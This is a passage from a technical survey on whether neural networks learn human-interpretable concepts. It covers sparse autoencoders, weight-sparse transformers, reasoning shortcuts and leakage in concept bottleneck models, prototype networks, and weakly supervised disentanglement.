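The masks also helped with classification. Rubinstein and colleagues cut out each object, encoded it separately, and classified the one they took to be the foreground. On a set of images with misleading backgrounds, accuracy was 78.5% with HQES masks and 71.5% with masks from the slot method. These figures show the accuracy possible if the foreground object can be identified, which remains difficult. One of the study's selection rules uses the true label and serves only to test the masks.

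### What is inside a slot

Even perfect separation of objects into slots leaves the properties of each object mixed. The training loss depends on a slot only through the image the decoder produces from it. If one network stores an object's colour and shape as two numbers in a slot, another can store their sum and difference, and its decoder can undo the change to produce the same image. Interaction asymmetry has the same limit because it guarantees recovery of each slot only up to an arbitrary recoding of its contents.

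To predict each object's properties, Locatello and colleagues trained a version of the network on labelled properties. Slots made that task easier because one small classifier could process every object. In the unlabelled version, people can see from a slot's mask which object it holds, but they can't read "red" from any particular number in the slot.

### Why sparsity can single out a direction

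A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to make the individual numbers readable. It takes a representation h from a trained network and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z lists the strength of each feature, the columns of W_dec are the dictionary entries, and σ sets most strengths to zero and allows none to be negative. The classic version minimises

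‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σᵢ zᵢ

so it pays for reconstruction errors and for the total strength of the active features. TopK, a popular alternative, drops the second term and keeps only the k strongest features.

The penalty can distinguish a code from a rotated version that fits equally well. Suppose that two perpendicular directions stand for "red" and "square", that each property is present independently with probability p, and that a present property has strength 1. If the penalty is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, a dictionary with these two directions has an average penalty of 2p. If we rotate the dictionary by 45 degrees, an image with one property needs two coefficients of size 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. An image with both properties needs a single coefficient of size 1.41. The average penalty is therefore √2(2p − p²).

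With p = 0.1, the penalty is 0.20 for the original dictionary and 0.27 for the rotated one, so it favours "red" and "square". At p = 0.5 the advantage shrinks, with penalties of 1.00 and 1.06, and above about 0.59 the rotated dictionary has the lower penalty. Sparsity therefore helps only when the properties are rare. A similar result holds for linear independent component analysis, where non-Gaussian sources make it possible to identify the right rotation.

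The penalty can also favor a code that isn't compositional. If the dictionary has room for a third entry that points halfway between "red" and "square", the penalty for a red square is 1.41 with that entry alone and 2 with the two separate ones. The penalty is therefore lower when each common combination has its own entry, as in the lookup code.

### The geometry that each design assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of σ determines which concepts an SAE can isolate. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, or JumpReLU, which adds a learned threshold, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Both therefore assume that a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest. TopK assumes that concepts lie in different directions from the origin and that every concept needs the same number of features.

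To test this, Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE with different assumptions, called SpaDE. Its features respond to the distance from stored prototypes, and their strengths must add up to one. They compared the designs in four settings:

- In two dimensions, they placed clusters of points at different distances from the origin. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored a perfect F1 of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but no more than 0.5 on one that it could not. (F1 counts both missed and false detections.) SpaDE scored 1 on both.
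- In 128 dimensions, they generated five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when k exceeded its number of directions.
- They trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar and looked for parts of speech. SpaDE had a perfect feature for each, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower.
- On DINOv2's representations of photographs from ten categories, SpaDE had the cleanest features. Four categories, including French horns and petrol pumps, each had a perfect one.

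Hindupur and colleagues designed the clusters to violate the assumptions of the older SAEs and to suit SpaDE, so the first two experiments illustrate the theory more than they rank the methods. They don't present SpaDE as the best design. SpaDE assumes distance separates the concepts, and all the tests used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas an object can be both red and square. They connect their argument to the impossibility theorem for disentanglement because in both cases the learner's bias has to match the structure of the data.

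The directions in a dictionary are also commonly assumed to be at right angles to each other. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that an overlap between two directions matters only to the extent that both features are active together. They measure this interference by multiplying the inner product of the directions, how often the two features are active at once, and the average product of their strengths when they are. In the simplest SAEs, whose encoder and decoder share weights and have no bias, training pushes directions towards right angles only among features that occur together. With more flexible encoders, even those features can overlap.

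### Concepts within concepts

Human concepts form hierarchies, which a flat dictionary handles badly. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a typical case from earlier work, known as absorption. A dictionary has one feature for "starts with the letter L" and another for the word "lion", and the general feature may stay off when the word is "lion". Someone who relied on the general feature's name would then wrongly conclude that "lion" doesn't start with L.

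*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tests several SAE designs on an artificial tree of 20 concepts, with 11 at the top level, three of which have three children each. Parent and child directions are perpendicular, but sibling directions may overlap. Two standard SAEs, one using ReLU and the other a variant of TopK, aligned the children with their parents and so lost the hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, kept the levels separate but gave siblings opposing directions, which the true concepts did not have.

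The paper's own design, MP-SAE, picks features one at a time. It chooses the dictionary entry that best matches the representation, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. The remainder is always perpendicular to the entry just subtracted, which suits a tree whose levels are perpendicular. MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the overlaps among siblings when the overlaps were small or moderate, but it too did worse when they were large. On real models, it rebuilt the representations more accurately with the same number of features. That is weaker evidence about concepts, because nobody knows the true tree inside those models.

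### Concepts with several dimensions

An ordinary SAE has to cover a circular quantity such as hue with many features, each for a narrow range of hues. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group the dictionary into blocks of a few directions each and apply the sparsity to whole blocks:

minimise ½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

where x is the representation, D the dictionary and z the code. Within an active block, the numbers can take any values. The method thus assumes that a representation is the sum of a few concepts, each of which varies within its own small subspace.

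On artificial data with known curved shapes such as circles and spheres, the block methods explained 93–97% of the variation in each component. A TopK SAE explained 53%, because it split each shape among several features. In DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model, the blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had 16 available.

Blocks also shorten the description of a representation. Stating which 8 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 64 bits, while stating which 24 of 3,000 separate features are active takes about 198. Fel and colleagues add the bits needed for the coefficients, the remaining error and the dictionary, and find that blocks of two to four dimensions give the smallest total for DINOv3.

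Their clearest example comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, and so does each SAE feature, whereas one block covers every orientation. People already had the concept of a curve's orientation before they looked at the block, and they could check it against the block by drawing curves at every angle.

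Inside a block, however, the rotation problem returns. The penalty depends only on whether the block is active, so the directions within it can rotate without changing the loss. Fel and colleagues apply principal component analysis to each block afterwards and colour the image patches by the result, so a person can inspect how the concept varies. To count as aligned in Marconato and colleagues' sense, a block must also have a mapping that a person can follow. A circle of orientations easily meets this requirement. It is less clear whether the same is true of a block that Fel and colleagues, after viewing the images, described as running from cabbage to cauliflower.

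### Do two runs find the same features?

The features an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting weights, which shouldn't matter if it uncovered the one true set of concepts in a network. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs from different starting weights, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They paired features across the two SAEs to maximize similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

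With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features still appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a feature that is easy to name may not appear in another run.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 96 runs on GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. They compared only decoder directions, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's.

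| SAE design | Active features per token | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The instability matters less than the number of unstable features suggests, because removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often corresponded to phrases and broader meanings. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but that share levelled off at about 8%.

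The unstable features differed from run to run but spanned much the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial example with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. Their SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the same plane but divided it into different features, much as different rotations divide the same pair of factors. A block-sparse method might treat such a plane as a single unit.

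Agreement between runs can also come from a bias they share. ReLU SAEs are the most stable in the table, yet they systematically miss concepts that no flat boundary can isolate. Features with matching directions may also differ in their effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing either feature of a matched pair from DINOv2 changes its output in the same way. The share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11, but whether both features in such a pair would receive the same name is still unknown.

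### Checking the names

After an SAE is trained, a language model usually names a feature by reading passages that activate it and writing a short explanation. Paulo and Belrose tested how well such explanations separate 100 passages that activate the feature from 100 that don't, and the average score was 0.72. This score measures whether the explanation fits the feature, so a feature can score well without matching any concept that a user cares about.

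Controls with random weights show that a good score proves little. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatic explanations could still score highly, although few of the features reappeared across runs. Even a random network preserves some of the patterns in its input text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a control for the SAE itself, in which its encoder or decoder is frozen at random values and only the rest is trained. If the frozen version scores about as well as the fully trained one on a standard metric, that metric can't show that the SAE has learned the model's features.

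*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares SAE features with human concepts more directly. It tests whether a few SAE entries, added with positive weights, can reproduce each direction that a concept bottleneck model learned from labels. The match is best at intermediate levels of sparsity and dictionary size. The test is useful, but it requires the labels that the SAE was meant to avoid. It also sets a lower standard than alignment, because a concept that can be reproduced only by adding several entries cannot be read from any one of them.

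A similar limit applies to aligning two dictionaries with each other. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the representations of different models and tried to make corresponding features agree. On real data, matching only the overall distributions did not make the features agree on individual inputs. We would expect this from the impossibility theorem, since different codes can have identical distributions. Adding known pairs for as little as 1% of the data restored the agreement.

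They also showed people the images that most activated a feature in one model and asked which of two sets came from the matching feature in the other model. For features that scored well on their alignment measure, the odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times those for unaligned features. This supports the measure, although recognising that two sets of images belong together is easier than agreeing on a name for what they share.

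### Sparse weights

An SAE describes a trained network without changing the features it computes with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the network itself sparse. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had few connections, which made it harder for a concept to be spread over many neurons.

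They trained these language models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other unit was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

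1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging a "bracket detector" over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause an error, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction supports this account of the circuit better than a plausible label would, because a wrong account would probably have predicted the wrong failures.

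With the total number of weights held fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the language model worse. Using larger models improved this trade-off, but sparse models still need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

The researchers themselves judged whether the circuits were understandable. They chose three that looked simple and studied each by hand for about a day. The automatic score for all 20 tasks measures only circuit size. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, extends the analysis to single weights. In its tests, a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

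The researchers built the tasks around "quotation mark" and "depth of nesting", concepts that programmers already had. They still applied these names after training, and some of the neurons had other uses elsewhere in the code. In the more complex circuits, concepts remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

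## Do interpretable-by-design classifiers learn the intended concepts from task labels?

Unlike slot networks and sparse autoencoders, which can learn without labels, some classifiers learn a short list of concepts from the correct answers alone and compute every answer from those concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a classifier can answer perfectly with the wrong concepts, despite the hope that having no other route to its answers would lead it to the right ones.

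### Correct answers from wrong digits

The main example uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The model takes images of two digits and predicts whether their sum is odd or even. Its first half, the concept extractor, assigns each image a digit from 0 to 9. Its second half, the inference layer, computes the answer from the two assigned digits. The training data label each pair's sum as odd or even but don't label the individual digits.

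Suppose that a programmer writes the inference layer by hand, so that it correctly adds the digits and checks the parity of the sum. Only the extractor is left to learn. Let α(a) be the digit it reports for a true digit a. Every answer is right if α(a) + α(b) has the same parity as a + b for all pairs, and there are two ways to achieve this:

- α keeps the parity of every digit. Each of the ten digits can then become any of five, which gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 maps.
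- α reverses the parity of every digit. The two reversals cancel in the sum, so another 9,765,625 maps work.

If α kept the parity of some digits and reversed that of others, a pair with one of each would get the wrong answer. In total, 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 maps give perfect answers, but only the identity reports the digits correctly. The rest are reasoning shortcuts, sets of wrong concepts that still yield the right labels. One of them reports 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, treats this as a failure of identifiability, the same problem behind the impossibility theorem for disentanglement.

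A more informative label can remove the shortcuts. If the model has to predict the sum itself, then α(a) + α(b) must equal a + b. For two copies of the same digit, this means 2α(a) = 2a, so α must be the identity. This argument holds only if the extractor processes each image separately, because an extractor that processed both together could map a 3 and a 5 to two 4s and still give the correct sum.

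Shortcuts could be dangerous in a driving model. If the rules require a car to stop for pedestrians and for red lights, the model can confuse the two and still give the right answer in every training scene. It may then fail in a new situation where the difference matters.

### When the model also learns the rule

An ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) learns its inference layer as well as its concepts, so the concepts have no fixed names. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore don't require α to be the identity. They say a model has the intended semantics if each learned concept matches one true concept, up to a one-to-one renaming of its values, and the inference layer undoes the renaming before applying the correct rule. A model that swaps the codes for 3 and 7 throughout would qualify. Someone would still have to work out which code stands for which digit, usually by comparing the codes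 with labelled examples.

A model that fits the training labels perfectly without the intended semantics has a joint reasoning shortcut. Write β for the learned inference layer, β* for the correct one and g for a combination of true concepts. If we consider only models that always give the same output for the same g, then

number of joint shortcuts = Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data] − C

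The sum runs over all pairs of α and β. The bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and C is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. The table gives estimates for the parity task with fewer digits.

| Digits in use | Shortcuts with the correct rule built in | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused parts of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
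| 6 | 2,980 | 4.45 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.39 × 10²⁰ | 4.21 million |

The figures for a built-in rule are about twice what the argument above gives, but this doesn't affect the comparison. The enormous numbers in the third column exaggerate the problem. If an extractor outputs only 0s and 1s, the learned rule for 5 + 7 can be anything, and the third column counts each possibility separately. The last column counts these variants as one. By that count, learning the rule multiplies the number of shortcuts for eight digits by about 16.

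Bortolotti and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the count is zero, every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics, given three conditions:

- The image determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- Hedging never pays. If two concept values lead to different answers, dividing the probability between them can't make the model more confident in an answer than choosing the better of the two.

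*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as being able to reverse the parity of both digits at once. It proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The check also requires the designer to supply the true concepts and the correct rule, which makes it of little use to someone who hopes the network will discover the concepts.

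### What trained models learn

The count shows which solutions are possible, but training might still favour the right one, so Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models on the sum task, which has no shortcuts, and the parity task, which has many. DeepProbLog has the correct rule built in, and the other models learn it. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, using the most favourable match between the learned concepts and the true digits.

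| | Sum: answers | Sum: concepts | Parity: answers | Parity: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| CBM without concept labels | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

We would expect the 0.07 from an extractor that reports one digit for all the even numbers and another for all the odd ones. Those two digits would each have an F1 of 0.33 and the other eight would score 0, which averages to about 0.07. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute such merging to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find the simplest solution that works. On rendered scenes with two to four objects, the models scored 0.99 on answers but only 0.19–0.25 on concepts.

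A model can fail to learn the intended concepts even when the task has no shortcuts. The CBM in the table was trained with a small extra loss term that rewards varied concept predictions. Without this term, its answers on the sum task still scored 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and the score for its learned rule fell from 1.00 to 0.37. The theorem covers only models that fit the labels as well as possible, and this model's predicted probabilities fit the labels less well.

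The researchers then tried the usual remedies on the parity task. They trained the model to reconstruct the image, to spread its predictions evenly over the concepts, or to give altered copies of an image the same concepts (contrastive learning). None of these remedies, alone or combined, improved the concepts or the learned rule. Training the inference layer directly on true digits didn't help either. This is unsurprising, because DeepProbLog has shortcuts even with a perfect rule.

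Contrastive learning stopped the extractor from merging digits. But an extractor can use all ten codes and still mix up the digits, for example by reporting some 3s as 3 and others as 5. When the rule is built in, even an extractor that separates the digits perfectly can name them wrongly. Of the 19.5 million maps, 28,800 keep all ten digits apart, and only one of those names them correctly. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes the same problem in models that assign each image to the nearest of several prototypes, one per concept value. All the images of a digit can cluster around a prototype that is labelled as a different digit.

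Training one extractor on several tasks can rule out more shortcuts. For example, an extractor that had to support both sums and parities would have no shortcuts left. However, in many applications it is hard to find enough tasks that depend on the same concepts.

Labelling the concepts corrects the extractor, but not necessarily the rule that the inference layer learns. In another experiment, the training data left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A CBM scored 0.99 on the kinds of pair it had seen and 0.01 on the missing pairs. It could have learned to extract the two parities and subtract the second from the first, which gives 0 or 1 on familiar pairs but −1 on the missing ones. With a label for every digit, the score on missing pairs rose only to 0.40. It reached 0.97 when the researchers also trained the inference layer on true digits and their correct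 answers.

### Extra information in a labelled concept

A second limitation of concept labels is that a CBM usually passes on a soft value for each concept, such as a 73% probability of a black wing, and this number can contain information about other things. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti et al., 2022) illustrates this leakage with four clusters of points on a plane. The concept is whether a point lies in the upper or lower half, which by design doesn't help predict the label. The table shows the soft values for an extractor that applies the standard logistic function to a point's height.

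| Height of cluster | Concept | Soft value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Lower | 0.12 | 0 |
| −1 | Lower | 0.27 | 1 |
| 1 | Upper | 0.73 | 0 |
| 2 | Upper | 0.88 | 1 |

The soft value identifies the cluster and therefore the label. In the experiment, a simple classifier predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy from soft values and 49.5% from hard values, which are soft values rounded to yes or no.

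They also reproduced a case from 2021 in which a model has only two concepts, "3" and "4", and must decide whether a digit is odd, but the data contain no 3s or 4s. Accuracy was 50.5% with hard concepts, which is about chance, as expected, and 67.3% with soft ones. Both soft values are close to zero for every image, but small differences between them still reflect the digit's shape.

Leakage depends on which of Koh and colleagues' three training methods the designer uses. Joint training directly rewards the extractor for storing extra information in the concepts. Sequential training removes that reward, but the second half can still use any extra information that happens to be in the predictions, as in the example with missing 3s and 4s. Independent training prevents the second half from learning what the extra information means.

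Hard concepts reduce leakage, although the literature is inconsistent on this. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) says that hard concepts leak more than soft ones, while *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) says that they leak less. Both cite the same 2021 work. Lockhart and colleagues' figures support the second view. A hard concept can still carry extra information through its mistakes, for example if the extractor misses black wings mainly in one species. With independent training, though, the second half of the model isn't trained on those mistakes, so it can't learn to use them.

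Rounding also discards useful uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues recover some of it by switching off random neurons, rounding the prediction, and averaging over many repetitions. When uncertainty about the concept helped predict the label, this raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2%. On the four clusters, where only leakage could have raised accuracy above chance, accuracy stayed at chance.

### Two ways to measure leakage

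Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage completely. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two jointly trained CBMs on rendered scenes. Both scored 1.000 for concepts and for answers. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept with its true value, which should not reduce accuracy. One model lost no accuracy, but the other scored 67 percentage points below a classifier trained on the true concepts. Its predicted concept probabilities had all been on the correct side of 50%, but the part of the model that predicts answers relied on their exact values.

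Their main measure, the concepts-task leakage score, asks whether a predicted concept ĉ is more informative about the answer y than the true concept c:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. A second score does the same for pairs of concepts, to detect whether one predicted concept is too informative about another. On eight data sets, the correlation between CTL and the loss of accuracy after correcting the concepts ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

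Makonnen and colleagues instead measure I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the predicted concepts add about the answer when all the true concepts are already known. The two measures have different blind spots. By the rules of mutual information,

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(ĉ; y | c) − I(c; y | ĉ)

so the difference inside CTL is the leaked information minus the information lost through poor prediction. If a model predicts a concept badly, the loss can hide the leak. Makonnen and colleagues' measure avoids this, but it ignores what a "wing" feature reveals about the beak, because the true beak concept is among the things already known.

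Their evidence is also more limited because it comes mainly from synthetic data with a known amount of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the researchers reduced the leakage, but some were negative in the smallest data sets, even though the true quantity cannot be negative.

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to look for causes of leakage. Leakage fell when training gave more weight to concept errors, but it levelled off above zero, and very high weights often hurt learning of the task. Leakage was worse when concepts could take a wider range of values than the yes-or-no labels require. An incomplete list of concepts also encourages leakage. For example, suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may encode clues about spread in "tumour grade". A doctor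 who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

### Is there a bottleneck at all?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the standard training objective. The objective rewards a feature for containing everything about its concept, with no penalty for containing other information. In principle, one feature could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly.

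Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds a penalty for any variation in a feature that its concept doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to

penalty = γ × (z − t)², with t = 3 if the concept is present and t = −3 if it is absent

where z is the feature and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If all images with black wings must have a value near 3, the feature has little room to record anything else about them. A person who corrects the concept also knows which value to insert.

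To test this, the researchers left some task-related properties out of the concept list. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the features removed, beyond what the listed concepts explained.

| | 3DShapes | CIFAR-10 | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, ordinary CBM | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% |
| Leakage, minimal CBM (large γ) | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| Accuracy, ordinary CBM | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
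| Accuracy, minimal CBM (large γ) | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

On 3DShapes, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that contain little information about it, so the ordinary CBM's perfect accuracy came almost entirely from leaked information. The remedy worked much less well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leaked information is difficult for such varied images.

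The paper's title overstates its case, because some earlier designs do have a bottleneck. One of them, the autoregressive CBM, predicts the answer from hard concepts. Its features leaked about as much as the ordinary CBM's on 3DShapes (18.4%), but its accuracy was only 29.7%, so the leaked information barely reached the answer. By contrast, concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, leaked more on another set of rendered scenes (43.2%) than a network trained without concepts (35.0%).

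The penalty also needs a label for every concept, since it pulls each feature towards a value that depends on the label.

### Parts that look alike to the model

Prototype networks use class labels alone and explain a decision by resemblance. ProtoPNet (2019), which introduced the version based on image parts, computes a feature vector zᵢ for each patch of an image and compares it with learned prototype vectors p, several for each class. The score for a prototype is its best match anywhere in the image:

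s(p) = maxᵢ similarity(zᵢ, p)

The closer the two vectors are, the higher the similarity score. Each class's score is a weighted sum of these similarity scores. During training, the network also replaces each prototype with the vector of a nearby patch from a real training image, so the explanation can show that patch. For example, a bird might be classified as a cardinal because its head looks like the cardinal's head in the patch.

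The explanation works only if the model and the person agree about what looks alike. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) shows a prototype and a patch that are close in the network's feature space but look very different. The study made this agreement measurable by showing people two prototype-patch pairs at a time and asking which pair was more similar.

A prototype can also be recognisable and still not help a person identify the class. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people judged prototypes for ten everyday categories. They found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes fully useful for identifying the class, and 20% of ProtoTree's, which are arranged in a decision tree. The study is small, but its familiar categories should have made the task easier than recognising birds.

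*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users repair prototypes that mix several things. A user looks at the patches that match a prototype and decides whether they fall into two groups. If so, the user sorts them, the model splits the prototype, and the user judges whether the new versions are more consistent. The instructions let the user decide what the two groups are, so two people could split the same prototype differently.

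Testing prototypes automatically requires images with annotated parts. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) calls a prototype consistent if it matches the same part, such as the beak, in a large enough share of the test images of its class. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent.

### Prototypes that never move

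In August 2026, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, proposed a simpler design. Earlier networks adjust their prototypes and their features at the same time, and need extra penalties to stop the prototypes from becoming copies of one another. OPAL fixes the prototypes in advance and trains only the features:

1. Give each class m output channels of its own, normally five. Each channel is a prototype, and its direction is perpendicular to all the others.
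2. At every location in the image, make all the channels compete for shares that add up to one, as the slots do in slot attention.
3. For each channel, keep its highest share and the location where it occurs.
4. Scale the resulting list of numbers to length 1 and choose the class whose anchor is nearest. A class's anchor gives equal weight to its m channels and none to the rest.

The anchor discourages a class from relying on a single part. If a class's five channels have total strength r (the Euclidean length of their part of the list), their similarity to the anchor is r when all five are equal, but r/√5 ≈ 0.45r when one channel has all the strength.

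OPAL correctly identified 85.6% of bird images, compared with 84.2% for an ordinary network of the same type. The competition in step 2 was important for separating the prototypes. Carretero and colleagues measured how often a class's prototypes chose the same location, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The score was 1.7 with the competition and 77.3 without it.

The next table shows how reliably the prototypes of different models stay on one part of a bird. Stability measures whether a prototype stays on its part when the researchers add noise to the image.

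| | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (2019) | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| PIP-Net (2023) | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN (2025) | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL (2026) | 50.5 | 75.9 |

OPAL clearly improves on ProtoPNet, but about half of its prototypes still fail the consistency test. LucidPPN does better, possibly because it trains on part masks from a separate model. When Carretero and colleagues removed both the competition and the maximum from OPAL, consistency fell to 40.3 while accuracy barely changed, at 85.0%. Training on class labels therefore does little to keep the network's parts consistent, and most of the constraint has to come from the architecture.

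Carretero and colleagues describe the selected patch as the exact evidence for a channel's contribution, but convolutional networks also leak information between image regions, so some of the evidence may lie outside the patch. As with IsoPartFormer, even a perfectly consistent prototype would identify a part but not which of its properties mattered.

OPAL also doesn't share prototypes between classes, so it needs 1,000 prototypes for 200 bird species. If two species of crow both have black wings, the model has to learn a separate black-wing prototype for each species, and no channel represents "black wing" in general.

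## How little human supervision is enough?

A classifier trained only on correct answers can still learn the wrong concepts, but labelling every concept on every image is expensive. A person can provide less expensive supervision by supplying pairs of images that have something in common, the time each image was taken, labels for a hundred images, or judgements of which things are alike. Each of these rules out some of the solutions that fit unlabelled images equally well.

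### Pairs that share some factors

Two neighbouring frames of a video usually differ in only a few respects. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that such pairs can be enough to separate the factors, even if nobody records what changed. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The factors are continuous and independent, and all have the same distribution. The last part costs little, because any continuous factor can be converted to its percentile.
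- The image is a smooth, invertible function of the factors, with a smooth inverse.
- The two images in a pair differ in a fixed number of factors, k. The learner knows k but not which factors they are.
- For every factor, there is some chance that two randomly chosen pairs have that factor, and no other, in common among the factors they share.

To see what the fourth condition means, suppose the factors are size, position and colour. One pair shares size and colour, and another shares size and position. Size is the only factor that both pairs share, so comparing them isolates it. If every pair shared both size and colour or neither, no two pairs could isolate either of them.

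Under these conditions, any model that obeys the same constraints and reproduces the distribution of pairs has disentangled features. Each feature is a one-to-one function of one factor, and only the order of the features is unknown.

We can use pairs of images that share one factor to tell the real factors from the rotated coordinates in the impossibility theorem, which we can't do with single images. For example, a medium-sized shape in the centre and a large shape on the right have the same first rotated coordinate (0.50), although they differ in both size and position. Pairs like this would appear in the data if the rotated coordinates were the real factors, but they never appear if the real factors are size and position.

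In practice k is usually unknown and varies from pair to pair. Locatello and colleagues therefore built a variant of the β-VAE that estimates which features a pair shares:

1. Encode both images. As in any VAE, each feature gets a Gaussian with a mean and a variance.
2. For each feature, compute the KL divergence δ between its two Gaussians.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest δ.
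4. Treat every feature below the threshold as shared, and replace its two Gaussians with their average. Leave the other features alone.
5. Rebuild both images from the resulting codes and train on the usual VAE loss.

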